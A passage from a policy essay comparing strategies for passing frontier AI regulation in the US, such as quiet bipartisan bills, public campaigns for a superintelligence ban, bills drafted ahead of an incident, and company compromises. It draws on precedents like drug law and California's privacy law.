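Bazelon and Yglesias attribute this to the party rivalry that Frances Lee studied, in which the opposition blocks popular laws to deny the president credit. That motive disappears on an obscure bill, because no member of Congress will face a primary challenge for supporting something voters have never heard of. They therefore advise advocates to work with a few interested members from both parties and avoid making a bill look like a win for one party.

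This rivalry may have hurt an AI bill in 2026. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican up for election that November, proposed making technology companies pay for the power data centers need. Newsweek reports that the bill failed in the Senate although Trump had said he would sign it. Husted's office blamed Democrats, who may have disliked the text but also had an obvious reason not to give him a popular achievement just before the election.

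The evidence for Secret Congress is mainly a list of quiet bills that passed, and a fair test would also count those that died in committee. Some very visible bills have also passed with votes from both parties. In November 2021, five months after the article appeared, Congress enacted an infrastructure package that reporters had followed all year. Congress also passed a gun law after the Uvalde shooting.

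The theory also addresses only partisan conflict. Keeping a bill quiet may stop the parties from fighting over it, but much of the resistance to frontier AI regulation has come from companies, and Culpepper found that companies do best when voters aren't watching. If the theory and Culpepper are both right, quiet bipartisan laws will mostly be ones that the affected industry accepts.

One law on Bazelon and Yglesias's list fits this well. In December 2020, Congress ordered an 85% cut over 15 years in hydrofluorocarbons, the potent greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The measure passed inside a huge spending bill, and Trump signed it although he had opposed most climate regulation. But the largest American producers, Honeywell and Chemours, wanted the law because they had already invested in substitutes and states had begun to write their own rules. Frontier developers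 are in a similar position on safety plans and perhaps audits, but not on a government power to block releases, so the precedent gives little hope of passing such a power quietly.

### The case for going public

Advocates of a public campaign largely agree with Culpepper that companies win when the contest stays among insiders. They conclude that only voters can threaten politicians with something worse than losing industry support. Most voters already distrust the industry, so advocates mainly have to organize them.

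Alex McCoy works for Humans First, an advocacy group trying to build such a coalition. He told Transformer that AI safety supporters will never match the industry's power unless they ally with other constituencies, and that if they stay out of ordinary politics, AI safety's "concerns will be left out". He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, cares most about extinction but agrees: "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

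ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, wants public attention on extinction risk. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that a ban would require governments to give up so much that they will act only under pressure from many directions. They say this pressure must be about extinction specifically, because people who vaguely dislike AI will accept half-measures. In a discussion under ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the group endorsed the view that only "a strong public movement driving government regulation" can solve the problem. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also says that politicians won't start negotiating a treaty without public awareness and support.

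ControlAI puts its own chance of success at about 10% with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. These are guesses, but some of the inputs are easy to check. The group thinks an average person must see each of its messages at least seven to ten times to remember it. It estimates that $50 million would pay for about 2 billion advertising views as well as its other work. If all of those views went to American adults, each would see about seven, enough to remember one message at the low end of the group's range. A campaign in every large democracy would cost considerably more.

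ControlAI has a better record with politicians than its size would suggest. It reports that with fewer than 15 staff it won the support of more than 110 British lawmakers, and that over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used its tools to contact their representatives. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compares it with eight other British campaigns and rates further funding as likely to be very cost-effective. However, signing a statement requires little of a politician, and no country has passed a ban.

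One of those eight campaigns, the Big Ask, succeeded. Friends of the Earth started it in 2005 to demand a law with binding annual cuts in Britain's carbon emissions. Supporters lobbied their own members of parliament, more than 400 of whom signed a motion in favour. The Conservative opposition backed the idea, the Labour government did not want to look weaker, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008 with hardly any votes against it, though it set five-year budgets instead of the annual targets the campaign wanted. The campaign worked because members of the public could repeat the demand in a sentence and both main parties wanted the credit.

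In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht doubts that AI safety can produce a demand like that. The right policy keeps changing with the technology, and a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something useless. Supporters also can't tell whether they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction the way they can observe a fall in road deaths when seat belt laws work. He expects more popular causes to take over such a movement, and opponents to dismiss even sincere public concern once they discover who funded the organizers.

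The objection that policy has to keep changing is strong against movements for technical rules such as computing thresholds. It is weaker against ControlAI and PauseAI, whose demand for a ban would not need to change with each new model. The risk that other concerns will take over the movement looks real. Transformer cites a poll in which extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI, and the post-election push in Congress was for a moratorium on data centers. A movement's worst members can also damage it. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman soon after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs.

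Industry money turned out to be a smaller obstacle than either camp expected. Leicht had predicted that safety groups could never match Leading the Future's spending. For the midterms, Gage counts $44.4 million from super PACs on the safety and populist side and $27.9 million from those favouring light regulation. Rival super PACs, as well as voters, could therefore counter industry money, at least in elections. Safety groups would find it harder to match the industry's lobbyists in every state capital.

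### Preparing a bill before an incident

Supporters can use public attention without trying to create it, for example by writing a good bill now and waiting for an incident that makes Congress want to act. American drug law is the best precedent for this strategy.

The 1906 food and drug law did not require companies to test medicines. Reformers introduced a much stronger bill in 1933, but it stalled for years. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the mixture without testing its toxicity. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. Congress then took up the bill, added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it, and passed it in 1938.

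Something similar happened a generation later. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959 and wanted a bill that would limit drug patents and make companies prove their drugs worked. By the summer of 1962, his colleagues had severely weakened the bill. Newspapers then reported that a sedative called thalidomide had caused terrible birth defects abroad, and that Frances Kelsey, a federal reviewer, had kept it off the American market. Both chambers soon passed a strengthened bill unanimously.

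Thalidomide was a safety failure. The 1938 law already covered drug safety, and Kelsey had used it to block the drug. The main new requirement in 1962 was proof that drugs worked, which had little to do with thalidomide, but Congress passed it because the text was ready. Even at the height of public anger, Congress did not restore the patent limits to the bill, although they threatened profits most directly.

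The Trump administration had no draft ready when it responded to Anthropic's Mythos model. Leicht thinks that it overreacted because it had built no expertise beforehand, and that it then designed its whole approach around cyberattacks. Giving software companies early access to a model like Mythos lets them fix their code before criminals can attack it. Early access makes little sense for a model that can design pathogens, since nobody can stockpile vaccines against all of them.

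A prepared bill should work best after an incident that is serious, clearly caused by AI, and small enough that normal politics continues. Leicht doubts that the worst AI risks will produce such an incident first. The strategy also fails if Congress has a worse bill ready or if the effective parts of the bill start too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect 18 months after passage. Still, drafting a bill takes few resources, and advocates can combine it with any of the other strategies.

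### Starting small or joining a popular cause

Drug law is also a precedent for passing a modest law and tightening it later. Congress required honest labels in 1906, proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Each law put officials in place who learned where it fell short. But the process took 56 years, and the two later steps came only after drugs had killed or maimed people. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can't rely on that pace. The strategy should work faster where the first law makes the next one easier to write, as a requirement for safety plans does for a requirement for audits. It fails if legislators think they have already dealt with the problem, or if a federal law freezes the states' rules at their current level.

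Supporters could also attach frontier rules to a bill on a subject voters care about. Chris Stokel-Walker argued in Transformer in November 2025 that pressure to protect children from AI could also help address frontier risks. This approach is appealing because few legislators will vote against a child safety bill.

A frontier AI clause attached to a popular child safety bill is still vulnerable. Leicht points out in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that an industry group that can't defeat a popular bill can still get a single clause removed. If the child safety groups have to choose between the frontier clause and the bill, they will drop the clause. Kefauver lost his patent limits in much this way. Attaching the clause should therefore work only when it costs companies little, or when its supporters have enough votes to defeat the whole bill. A bill that Congress has to pass, like the spending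 bill that carried the hydrofluorocarbon cuts, may be safer than a popular one, though companies can use it for preemption too.

### Using public anger as a threat

Advocates can also point to public anger and offer companies a milder law. California's privacy law is a precedent. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent his own money to get a strict privacy measure onto the November 2018 ballot. Technology companies disliked it, partly because it would have let consumers sue over many kinds of violation and partly because legislators find it hard to amend laws that voters have passed. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable bill by 28 June. On that day, the legislature unanimously passed a bill that limited the right to sue mainly to data breaches. When companies then tried to weaken the law, Mactaggart put a new measure on the 2020 ballot,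 and voters approved it.

Mactaggart threatened companies with a ballot measure that had a set text and a vote date, and he could withdraw it. The ballot measure behind California's children's chatbot law had much the same features. Anger at AI in Congress has no set text or deadline, and nobody can call it off. No safety group can promise that opponents of data centers will drop their opposition if companies accept audits, so companies have less reason to make that concession.

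### Is it undemocratic to keep an issue quiet?

Frontier AI could affect everyone, including people who never chose to use it, which is a serious objection to settling the rules in private. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on AI campaigning, says, "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room." It adds that one side, not the public, has turned up organized at every stage.

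Leicht says the objection keeps him up at night, but he replies that voters elect representatives to work on difficult problems and can judge the results afterwards. He wants to delay the public's say rather than remove it, and thinks the public will eventually weigh in whatever the experts do.

This is a reasonable defence of ordinary legislative bargaining, since most laws pass without much public debate. But the defence depends on whether voters can find out what legislators decided and change it. Arnold's work on traceability suggests they often can't find out, and a law that overrides state rules would be hard to reverse because repeal would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. Leicht's suggestion that groups spend money to keep politicians off the subject is also harder to defend than choosing not to campaign.

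A private deal would be easier to justify if negotiators published the text well before a recorded vote and any preemption expired after a few years. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June limited preemption to three years. Such conditions would give opponents time to mobilize, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants the deal to pass.

### Should companies compromise now?

Leicht also argues that companies that resist every proposal push moderate advocates into alliances with people who would happily damage the industry. The companies would gain a few months without regulation but face much harsher rules later. He proposes a trade in which Congress adopts narrow but substantial frontier rules, including at least light testing before release, and overrides a somewhat broader set of state laws. Negotiations would start in private so that neither side would lose allies if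 the talks failed.

A company should accept a compromise if it reduces the chance of a harsher law enough to justify the cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a compromise would cost the company $30 million, and that without one there is a 40% chance of a harsh law that would cost it $150 million. Refusing then has an expected cost of $60 million. If the compromise cuts the chance of the harsh law to 10%, accepting has an expected cost of $45 million, so the company should accept. If the chance falls only to 30%, because the advocates who negotiated the compromise don't control the angriest voters, accepting has an expected cost of $75 million, so the company should refuse.

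In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht writes that Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores quite plausibly guaranteed that Hochul would sign the RAISE Act, because it turned a moderate bill into a symbol of resistance to big technology companies. If so, the attention helped get the bill signed but did less to preserve its contents, since Hochul had most of the text replaced.

Companies would now have to concede more to get a deal in Congress. The three frontier bills of December would all let the government block models, and none would override stronger state laws. Companies that rejected Leicht's trade may come to regret it, while advocates who rejected it look wiser than he expected, because he had warned that the chances for frontier policy would shrink after the midterms. Both judgments could change if the bills fail or if companies get them weakened. Some in the industry already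 seem to want to negotiate. Hashim and colleagues note that Greg Brockman, one of Leading the Future's largest donors, has joined Sam Altman in calling for standards to keep people in control of AI.
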